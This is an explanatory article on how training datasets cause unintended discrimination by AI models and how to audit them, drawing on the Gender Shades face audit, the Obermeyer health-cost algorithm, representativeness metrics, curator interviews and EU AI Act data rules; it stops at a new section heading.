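# Bias from training datasets: how size and curation affect discrimination by AI models, and how to audit data before training

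## How training data can make a model discriminate

Bias from training datasets is the tendency of an AI model to treat some groups of people worse than others because of the examples it learned from. A training dataset is the collection of those examples, which may be texts, captioned images, or labelled records such as old loan applications marked to show who repaid. Usually nobody intends the bias. A company gathers the data it can get, trains a model that scores well overall, and learns later, often from an outsider, that the model fails far more often for one group. This is called unintended discrimination, meaning worse errors, decisions or portrayals for one group that no one designed into the model. It matters most where the group shares a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment.

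### From examples to decisions

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, software feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the label (the answer recorded in the dataset), and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the output closer to the label. It repeats this over the whole dataset, sometimes many times, until the average error is small. The label for a lending model might be whether the borrower repaid, while for a chatbot in the main phase of training it is the next piece of the text.

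Training does not distinguish patterns that belong to the task from patterns that got into the data some other way. If past managers hired few women, being a woman predicts rejection in the records, and a model fitted to those records will learn that pattern because it lowers the average error. Most algorithms exploit crude correlations, according to *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020), and those correlations are often by-products of social relationships or of chance. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no proper connection to the task is called a shortcut.

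Training a model to minimize its average error can also harm small groups. A group's share, or group share, is the fraction of examples that come from or depict that group. If a group's share is 5%, cutting its error rate from 30% to 10% lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point. Cutting the error rate for everyone else from 6% to just under 5% lowers it by the same amount. Ordinary training doesn't favor the first improvement, and the second may well be easier to achieve because there are nineteen times as many examples to learn it from.

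### Two meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias means systematic error, as when a thermometer always reads two degrees high. Taking more readings does not remove the error. In law and everyday moral discussion, bias means unfair treatment.

Statistical bias and discrimination do not always occur together. A photo archive with too many sunny days is statistically biased without being unfair to anyone. A hospital algorithm can predict its target about equally well for Black and White patients and still pass over the sicker Black patients, as in a real case described below. From here on, "bias" means a systematic skew in a dataset or its labels, and "unintended discrimination" means the unfair result.

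### Four routes from data to discrimination

The simplest way training data can make a model discriminate is by including too few examples of a group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites earlier research in which face recognition systems from Western countries tended to do better on Western faces, and systems from Asian countries on Asian faces. A likely reason is that each system learned from mostly local faces. A group can also have too few examples in a dataset that matches the population. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a proportional dataset of 10,000 people includes only 100 of its members, which may be too few.

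Selection bias is a systematic difference between what entered the dataset and what the dataset should represent. Most large face datasets are built by running a face detector, a program that finds faces in photographs, and keeping the faces it finds. Megaface's collectors selected a million images this way. If the detector misses darker-skinned faces more often, the dataset will contain a smaller share of them than the original photographs did, however many photographs the collectors process. Choosing famous people can also skew a dataset. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that was long the standard test of face recognition, was by one estimate 77.5% male and 83.5% White. Selection bias should be measured against the reference population, the people on whom the model will be used.

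A model can also discriminate against a group that is well represented in its training data. One cause is association bias, in which the group appears with certain words, topics or labels more often than its share of the data predicts. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who tested analogies on Word2Vec, a system that learns from text to represent words as lists of numbers. Word2Vec completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and training it on more text with the same associations would only have reinforced that answer.

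Newer systems have the same problem. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested five vision-language models, which process images and text together, and measured the probability each gave to the answer "Yes" for a range of personality traits. The models tended to associate negative traits with darker skin and positive ones with lighter skin. Perhaps unexpectedly, men received above-average probabilities on more than 60% of the negative traits, while four of the five models put women at or below the average on every one. Because the study measured outputs, its results suggest that the training data contains these associations but don't show where.

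Label bias occurs when labels are systematically wrong for one group, or measure the wrong thing for that group. A hiring model trained on supervisors' ratings learns their prejudices as well as their judgement. A policing model trained on recorded crime partly learns where police looked for crime. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues, 2019) gives both examples, though its own case was health care.

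### Why deleting the protected attribute does not work

Removing the column for sex or ethnicity from the records before training does not prevent discrimination, because other recorded features can act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about the removed one. Loftus, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that in many settings an address predicts race with fairly high accuracy. A person's choice of words may also reveal their gender or upbringing.

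A model can widen the gap between two groups even when its inputs don't include group membership. Suppose a lender has records of two equally large groups of applicants, living in two equally large districts. Four fifths of group A live in the south, and four fifths of group B live in the north. In both districts, past loan officers approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The lender deletes the group column and trains a model to predict approval from district alone. The past approval rate was 56% in the south (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%) and 44% in the north. If the lender now approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%, it approves all applicants in the south and none in the north, which amounts to 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 60.

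Deleting the district as well only shifts the problem to another proxy. Kusner and Loftus use parole as an example. A court could drop ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number may reflect past racial bias in policing. The choice is then between throwing out all the data and keeping data known to be biased. Deletion also prevents auditors from checking how the model treats each group if they do not know who belongs to which.

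### Measuring the difference

A check for discrimination mainly compares error rates and selection rates across groups. A group's error rate is the share of decisions about its members that are wrong. The error gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the good outcome, such as a job, a loan or a place in a programme. The selection-rate difference is the highest group selection rate minus the lowest.

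Suppose a model screens 1,000 job applicants, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and half of each group is qualified.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Qualified but rejected | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| Unqualified but selected | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Total errors | 36 | 34 | 70 |
| **Error rate** | **4%** | **34%** | **7%** |
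| Selected | 450 | 24 | 474 |
| **Selection rate** | **50%** | **24%** | **47.4%** |

The model is right 93% of the time, but its error rates for the two groups differ by 30 percentage points and its selection rates by 26. The gap in error rates is even wider among qualified people, with the model rejecting 4% of them in group A and 60% in group B. Overall accuracy barely reflects these differences. It would still be 91.4% if the model automatically rejected all 100 applicants from group B.

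Selection rates are also used as a rough legal test. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, as Kusner and Loftus describe it, no group's selection rate should be below 80% of the highest group's. Group B's rate is 48% of group A's.

Selection rates and error rates can both mislead. Comparing selection rates between groups requires no labels, so bad labels don't affect the measurement, but a difference may reflect a real difference in qualifications. Error rates account for qualifications, but they are only as reliable as the record of who was qualified. If prejudiced managers created that record, a model that copied their decisions perfectly would have an error rate of zero in both groups while repeating their prejudice.

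A model cannot meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once. One standard is that among people who truly have some outcome, such as repaying a loan, the model predicts it equally often in each group. Another, called calibration, is that among people with the same prediction, the outcome occurs equally often in each group. Loftus and colleagues report proofs that these two standards conflict except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or an outcome equally common in both groups. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of error matters for the model's intended use.

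### *Gender Shades*: errors hidden by the average

Buolamwini and Gebru carried out the audit that made error rates by group widely known. In the spring of 2017, they examined two collections of faces that researchers used as standard benchmarks for testing models. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, the US government's collection, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A (4.4%) were darker-skinned women.

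So they built a more even test set, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru then ran the portraits through three commercial products that classify a face as male or female. The error rates were these:

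| Product | Overall | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Much of this would have been harder to see on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people. Weighting IBM's four error rates by the group shares in IJB-A gives an overall error rate of about 5%, compared with 12.1% on the balanced set.

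The South African portraits were of even quality and covered a wide range of skin types, yet Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in them and none of the men or lighter-skinned women, so poor photographs do not explain the gap. Skin colour alone does not explain it either, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on any other group. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were under-represented in the products' training data. This is only a plausible inference, because the two collections found to be skewed were benchmarks and none of the three companies disclosed its training data.

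The companies' later updates support the inference. In June 2018 Microsoft announced an update that cut error rates for darker-skinned people by a factor of up to 20. It had expanded and revised its training data and started collecting more with skin tone, gender and age in mind. It had also improved the classifier, so the gains cannot be attributed to the data alone. All three companies released new versions, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites this as evidence that publishing results for each group can push vendors to act. By August 2018 the gap between the best- and worst-served groups on the same portraits had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++. IBM's had only halved, from 34.4 to 16.7.

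The problem has lasted in face recognition, a broader task than gender classification. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested matched photographs less reliably for some demographic groups than for others. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that NIST's September 2026 results still show disparities. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face recognition misidentification as of March 2026. Data is not the only cause of these arrests. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

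### The health-cost algorithm: a label that measured the wrong thing

Hanna Wallach, a Microsoft researcher who worked on the 2018 update, warned at the time that systems trained to mimic the decisions of a biased society will reproduce its biases. Adding more faces to the training data does not prevent this. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues documented an example in American health care.

Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The places are expensive, so an algorithm scores patients by risk. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm used age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs from the previous year's insurance claims. Its designers had left race out. They trained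 it to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, as a stand-in for medical need.

The researchers had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm was fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the match was about as close elsewhere on the scale. But the algorithm was unfair when judged by health, because Black patients at the threshold for automatic entry had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

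Both findings hold because the health system spends $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and making its cost predictions more accurate will not fix this. To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically admitted patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

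Human review corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if staff had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the label. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

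A larger dataset would not have fixed the problem. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national records of 3,695,943 patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital's, and Black patients still had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same patients, predictors and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of it may have remained because cost was still part of the new label.

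## Setting the requirements: purpose, groups, labels and legal duties

The health-cost algorithm was flawed before training began because its designers used the next year's spending as a measure of medical need. Anyone judging a dataset should therefore have four decisions in writing before counting its contents: what the model is for, who makes up the reference population, which groups to compare, and what each label should measure. Counts are hard to interpret without these decisions. For example, a dataset in which 4% of the people are women is seriously skewed for a hiring tool but about right for a tool that assesses prisoners in England.

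### One archive, two uses

Suppose a company wants an app that examines a phone photograph of a mole and tells the user whether to see a doctor. A hospital offers it 50,000 photographs from its skin clinic, each with a diagnosis. The archive is a poor match for the app because nearly everyone in it had a mole that already worried a doctor, and the clinic used a good camera under bright light. It would be close to ideal for a tool that sorts the clinic's own referrals.

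The diagnoses need the same scrutiny, because counting the photographs by skin colour would not reveal problems with the labels. If "harmless" means that a laboratory examined the tissue, the label is reliable, but it exists only for patients whose doctor ordered a biopsy. If it means that a doctor looked and saw nothing wrong, the label records an opinion, and any tendency of doctors to overlook melanoma on dark skin will produce wrong labels.

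Choosing the reference population also takes some thought. The app's current users may be mostly young and light-skinned. If the dataset matched them, the app would probably work worst for people who haven't tried it yet. Matching the dataset to all adults with a phone costs more but is easier to defend for a health app.

The same mismatch occurs in research. In *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) give the example of COCO, a collection of photographs made for teaching models to understand everyday scenes. It contains no information about the people in the pictures, so a researcher who wants to test whether a model treats them equally must first pay annotators to guess which groups those people belong to. Citing an earlier survey, they report that only eight of the 28 computer-vision datasets that fairness researchers used between 2014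 and 2021 were designed with fairness in mind. Five of those eight dealt with facial analysis, so they are little help in testing a model that tracks body posture.

A narrow purpose makes a dataset easier to judge, but people who build datasets are under pressure to make them broader. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had curated at least one dataset with fairness in mind. One wanted small datasets for specific applications, arguing that a single dataset for all of South Asia would not capture the region's diversity. Another doubted that anyone would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some responded by building small datasets for testing models rather than training them.

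### Choosing the groups

Categories that suit one country can be wrong for another. A curator told Zhao and colleagues that fairness work usually deals with gender or race, but that race does not work the same way in a South Asian country as it does in America. Someone setting requirements there might need to ask about caste, religion or first language instead.

Finer categories are usually better in principle, but curators often gave them up for lack of data or time. One used regions as broad as "Asia" while acknowledging how varied they are. Others thought it wrong to divide everyone into male and female, but used medical records that did so because no others existed. A coarse category can hide a badly served group inside a well-served one, so the requirements should at least list the distinctions that the dataset cannot capture.

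Teams also need to decide which intersections of groups to check. In the portrait study by Buolamwini and Gebru, darker-skinned women fared far worse than either women or darker-skinned people as a whole. But checking every intersection can require a very large sample. Two sexes, six skin types and five age bands make 60 combinations, so including 100 people in each would take 6,000 people if recruiters could pick exactly whom they needed. If they sampled at random and the rarest combination made up 0.2% of the population, they would need about 50,000 people to expect 100 from it. One of the interviewed curators also complained that fixing the balance on one dimension tends to upset another. It is more practical to choose a few intersections where there is some reason to expect harm, and to name them before looking at the data so that nobody can pick the ones with favourable results afterwards.

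### Finding out who belongs to which group

The three common ways to learn a person's group are to ask the person, have someone else judge by looking, and use software to guess from a name or picture.

Asking people directly is the most accurate way to record ethnicity, gender identity or disability, because these categories largely depend on how people describe themselves. It also lets people know what the data is for and refuse. Refusals can skew the result, because people who have reason to distrust the collector may decline more often. Some countries also limit by law what can be asked. A curator in the interviews who wanted annotators from varied backgrounds found that asking about certain personal attributes might be illegal.

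Annotators who look at a photograph record how someone appears, which is sometimes the right thing to record. A face detector responds to the brightness of the skin in the image, whatever the person's ancestry, so a dermatologist's rating of skin type suits a test of the detector better than a census category would. But appearance is a weak guide to race and gender identity, and Andrews and colleagues warn that annotators add their own biases and that a wrong label can hurt the person who receives it. Annotating photographs also limits an audit to visible traits, so it can't show whether a model treats people with epilepsy differently, for example.

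Software is the cheapest method and often the only affordable one for hundreds of millions of images, but its errors can be concentrated in the group being studied. An auditor who used IBM's 2017 gender classifier to count the women in a photo archive would have missed about a third of the darker-skinned women. Surnames reveal a lot about origin in some places and little in others, and Black and White Americans share many surnames.

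Even small errors in group labels distort an audit when one group is much smaller than another. In the previous section's hiring example, group A had 900 applicants and an error rate of 4%, and group B had 100 applicants and an error rate of 34%. Suppose that 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, and that these mistakes are independent of the model's errors. Then 45 members of A are labelled B, and 5 members of B are labelled A. Of the 140 people labelled B, nearly a third belong to A. The measured error rates become 4.2% for A and 24.4% for B, so the gap appears to be about 20 percentage points instead of 30, even though 95% of the labels are correct. B's apparent share of applicants also rises from 10% to 14%.

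The methods differ more in consent than in accuracy. A Creative Commons licence lets others reuse a photograph. It covers the photographer's copyright, but the person pictured may never have agreed to anything. Collectors often treat the licence as permission to put the photograph in a dataset, which Andrews and colleagues call a misconception. They read European and Chinese data protection law as requiring the pictured person's consent for faces, and a biometric privacy law in Illinois requires it even for public images. Blurring faces may not be enough to hide people's identities, because systems trained on whole bodies can re-identify blurred people more often than chance.

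Informed consent does not rule out harmful uses of data. In one study that Andrews and colleagues discuss, the participants had given informed consent, and the researchers trained a model to tell Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces apart. Critics objected that it could assist the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. A dataset with good group labels can be used to discriminate as well as to detect discrimination, which is a reason to store the labels separately and write down who may use them.

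### What gets in the way of a fair dataset

Zhao and colleagues interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024, and their findings show how reasonable requirements can fail in practice. The participants all worked with images, text or both and had chosen to work on fairness, so the interviews identify obstacles but provide little evidence of how common each one is.

The data is often missing. A curator who wanted pictures from around the world found plenty from India, Japan and the United States but very few from the Middle East or Africa. Sending people to collect more can mean buying them smartphones first. Another curator wanted to cover more languages but ended up with Spanish and Arabic. One person spent two years downloading items by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection.

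Suitable annotators are also hard to find. An offer of $75 to $100 an hour did not attract enough medical experts to label X-rays and other scans. Local annotators labeled architectural styles better than outsiders, but companies that supply annotators may refuse to reveal who the annotators are or where they live. A buyer then can't check whether the people judging, say, offensive language belong to the groups it targets. These companies also kept pay confidential, which matters because many participants considered fair treatment of workers part of a dataset's fairness.

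Some standard quality checks work against the aim. When annotators disagree, curators usually keep the majority's answer. On subjective questions, this always removes the minority's view, even though the minority may be the people with first-hand knowledge. But if curators keep the disagreement, a journal reviewer may mistake low agreement for poor work.

A finished dataset can also stop meeting its requirements. Many datasets consist of links to pages or posts, and the balance between groups may change as links stop working. Curators have to watch for this and find replacements, usually after their funding has ended. They rarely know who is using the dataset or for what purpose.

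### Putting a number on "representative"

People use the word "representative" loosely, and a figure makes the claim possible to check. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose one for surveys and suggest it for auditing training datasets as well. It is one minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

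GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the dataset and qᵢ is its share of the reference population. A score of 1 means the shares match exactly, and 0 means the dataset contains only groups absent from the reference population.

Suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the population, and 70%, 20% and 10% of a dataset. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 percentage points. Half their sum is 20 points, so the index is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. A fifth of the dataset would have to move from the first group to the other two to match the population.

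On Hadfield and Konya's scale, scores from 0.8 up are "Excellent". But the third group in this dataset has only half the share it should. The index adds up all the differences, so very different datasets can score about the same:

| | Population | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Group B | 30% | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Group C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0% |
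| **Index** | | **0.80** | **0.82** | **0.80** |
| Design effect | | 1.21 | 2.69 | 1.06 (A and B only) |
| Groups present | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Dataset 2 has the best score and almost no one from group C. Dataset 3 has no one from group C at all.

Because the index treats over-representation and under-representation alike, Hadfield and Konya recommend reporting the design effect with it. This measures how much precision an analyst loses by weighting the data to match the population's shares. When every group is present, it equals the sum of qᵢ²/pᵢ, which grows fast when a group is scarce in the data. Weighted results from 1,000 people in Dataset 1 are as precise as results from about 830 people sampled at random. For Dataset 2 the figure is about 370. The calculation leaves out any group with no members, so Dataset 3 scores best despite missing at least one group. A separate diversity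 score, the proportion of sizeable groups with at least one member present, reveals such gaps. The design effect applies to estimates about a population, such as a model's overall error rate on a test set, and doesn't predict how well a model will learn.

Scores also depend heavily on how finely the auditor divides people. Hadfield and Konya applied the index to seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants a round. The average score was 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent, and 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. Part of that drop is unavoidable because 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 combinations in the right proportions. The best achievable score for these combinations was about 0.79, and the survey reached only 43% of that.

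An index can hide missing combinations of groups in the same way. Suppose a population has equal numbers of lighter-skinned women, lighter-skinned men, darker-skinned women and darker-skinned men. A dataset made up half of lighter-skinned women and half of darker-skinned men scores a perfect 1.00 on both sex and skin colour, but only 0.50 on the four combinations. An index is therefore only worth quoting with its list of groups, which is one more reason to fix the list in advance.

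Finally, the index measures who is in the dataset but not how they came to be included. The mole archive could match the country's adults on age, sex and skin type even if it contained only people with suspicious moles.

### Population shares, equal shares or a minimum count

Matching the population is a natural default, and often the wrong target for a small group. Suppose that three groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the population and that the budget allows 10,000 people. It could be spread in several ways:

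| | Population shares | Square-root shares | Equal shares | At least 500 each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 9,000 | 7,034 | 3,333 | 8,636 |
| Group B | 900 | 2,224 | 3,333 | 864 |
| Group C | 100 | 741 | 3,333 | 500 |
| Index against the population | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.96 |

Population shares are best for estimating a figure about the whole population, such as the model's overall error rate or how common a disease is. They give an imprecise estimate for group C. If the model gets 10 of the group's 100 members wrong, the group's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.

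Equal shares are best for comparing groups, because each group's error rate is then about equally precise. The balanced parliamentary portraits were chosen for this reason. However, the overall error rate in such a test set doesn't match that of any real population unless the results are weighted, and two thirds of the people come from groups that make up a tenth of the population. Recruiting so many can put pressure on those who are easiest to reach. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to reduce racial bias that involved soliciting homeless people of colour.

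Square-root shares are a compromise in which each group's target is proportional to the square root of its population share. This raises the targets for small groups and lowers them for large ones. Hadfield and Konya offer this as a separate index for planning a survey.

For many audits, a minimum count is the most useful of the four. Including 500 people from a group narrows the plausible range for a 10% error rate to about 7% to 13%, while the other groups lose almost nothing and the index barely changes. But the index ranks the equal dataset far below the proportional one, so a rule requiring a high score against the population would reject the dataset best able to reveal unequal treatment. Hadfield and Konya let users replace the population with any other set of target shares, and they say the choice is partly ethical. It is defensible to count every person equally or to give more weight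 to those whom a mistake would hurt most.

Training data and test data do not need the same target. Developers commonly train on whatever mixture works best and test on enough people from every group.

### Datasheets and purpose statements

A datasheet is a form on which a dataset's creators answer standard questions about it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, based on the datasheets that accompany electronic components. Their questions cover why the dataset was made, what and whom it contains, how the data was collected and cleaned, who labelled it, which uses suit it, how others can get it and who maintains it. Dataset cards and data statements are similar. The most useful answers for judging a dataset are those that show its limitations, such as which groups are missing, which labels are guesses and which uses the creators advise against.

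Creators usually fill in a datasheet at the end, when they can fit the account to the data they happened to get. To address this weakness, Andrews and colleagues suggest writing a purpose statement before collection starts that sets out the motivation, the desired composition, the permitted uses and the intended users. Other researchers could review it in advance, as some journals now do with plans for experiments. Readers can later compare the dataset with what its creators wanted. For example, if the statement called for 20% of the faces to be of people over 65 and the dataset has 6%, readers can see the shortfall, whereas a datasheet written afterwards might report only the 6%.

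Companies that build large models publish much less than a datasheet would require. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) cites Stanford's December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that the composition of training data is among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason not to disclose what is in their data.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

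European law makes much of this a duty for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists as examples tools that sort CVs, score exams or decide who gets a loan, and safety components of products such as surgical robots. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

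Article 10 applies to training, validation and test data. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires datasets to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. A model for Portuguese hospitals therefore needs data that fits Portuguese patients, not just the average European. These requirements also cover labels, according to a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

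The article also requires providers to record where the data came from and why it was first collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data measures, the step that failed in the health-cost case. They must examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, take measures against those biases, and identify gaps in the data. A combination of datasets may meet the standard even if no single one does, so a proportional training set with a separate, balanced test set could qualify.

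There is no numerical threshold for how representative a dataset must be, but technical standards should help. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes a draft, prEN 18284, that would define metrics for representativeness and completeness. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* lists a companion standard on bias. The key standards were already late when the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the end of 2026. A list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, still shows the bias standard as under development, alongside others that carry a 2026 date.

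Partly because of those delays, the EU postponed the duties. The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June. Under the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 10 will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

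Few commentators welcomed the delay. The digital rights network EDRi objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that people must wait longer for important safeguards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU postponed them without reducing them. The postponement changes less than it seems to for a team choosing data now, because a system launched in 2028 may well learn from data collected in 2026, and no one can go back and ask people for consent or for their ethnicity once the collection is over.

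### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law generally forbids processing data on people's ethnicity, which an audit by ethnicity needs. Ethnicity is one of the "special categories" of personal data, along with health, religion, sexual orientation and a few others. Sex and age are not, so comparing men and women faces fewer legal obstacles than comparing ethnic groups.

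The original AI Act contained an exception in Article 10(5) for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Processing must be "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits on re-use and up-to-date security measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect the data.
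- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The main change is that the exception now extends to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union give the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences, whose biases can exclude some groups from public services. The newly covered providers and deployers may use the exception, but the text states that it does not oblige them to look for bias. The exception is already available, because the Omnibus took effect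 on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Omnibus's recitals explain that providers should be able to start bias checks before the high-risk duties begin.

The conditions will cause some practical problems. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties makes it hard to bring in an outside auditor, who might be best placed to find the problem. The duty to delete prevents a team that has corrected a bias from rerunning the comparison on the same records a year later. The team will need fresh data or a separate group of consenting volunteers. The condition about synthetic data requires teams to consider a substitute that the curators in the interviews distrusted. One of them said that artificial examples may fill some gaps but still come from the same underlying distribution.

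Privacy advocates worry instead that organisations will collect sensitive data too freely. According to a summary on Mondaq, the EU's data protection authorities listed the extension among their main concerns in January 2026, when it was still a proposal. EDRi argues that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards. The six conditions are a fair attempt to let organisations find bias without leaving sensitive data exposed, but their effect depends on whether anyone checks that organisations comply.

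The law may change again. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that in October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position for a separate "data omnibus", which would open up more personal data for AI training in general, not just for detecting bias.

### Disclosure laws and what they leave out

Someone who buys a model, or studies one from outside, usually cannot see the training dataset, but two laws now require developers to publish a summary of it. California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, has applied to developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026. Its required "high-level summary" must cover twelve topics, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned it, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently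 detailed summary" of the content used for training.

The case for such laws, as Orr describes it, is that they let copyright holders, privacy campaigners and researchers check whether developers respected their interests, and give customers better information for choosing between products. The AI company xAI argues that the Californian law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. A federal court rejected its challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

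The first summaries give little detail. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, users and human labellers, which would be true of most large developers. Orr notes that the disclosures offer no way to judge or compare how a dataset might affect particular populations, and calls them "transparency theater", a phrase from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek.

Orr argues more broadly that more detail of the same kind would not be enough, because a list of contents shows what is in the dataset but not why it is there. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run their own crawlers, programs that collect web pages, and none of them reveals how its crawler finds pages or which it fetches first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Documentation written afterwards makes a messy, improvised process look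 like a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the fact that someone could have decided otherwise.

This is partly persuasive. A perfect inventory of the health-cost algorithm's insurance claims might not have alerted anyone to its badly chosen label. But Orr may undervalue plain numbers. A table of training faces by sex and skin type from the companies in the *Gender Shades* audit would have explained much of their systems' error, and no summary published under either law has so far included such a table.

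## How much data is needed, and from whom

More data is the usual remedy when a model does worse for one group. It often helps, but it only removes errors caused by having too few examples. Before paying for more data, a team should find out how much of the model's error on that group has this cause.

### Splitting a group's error into parts

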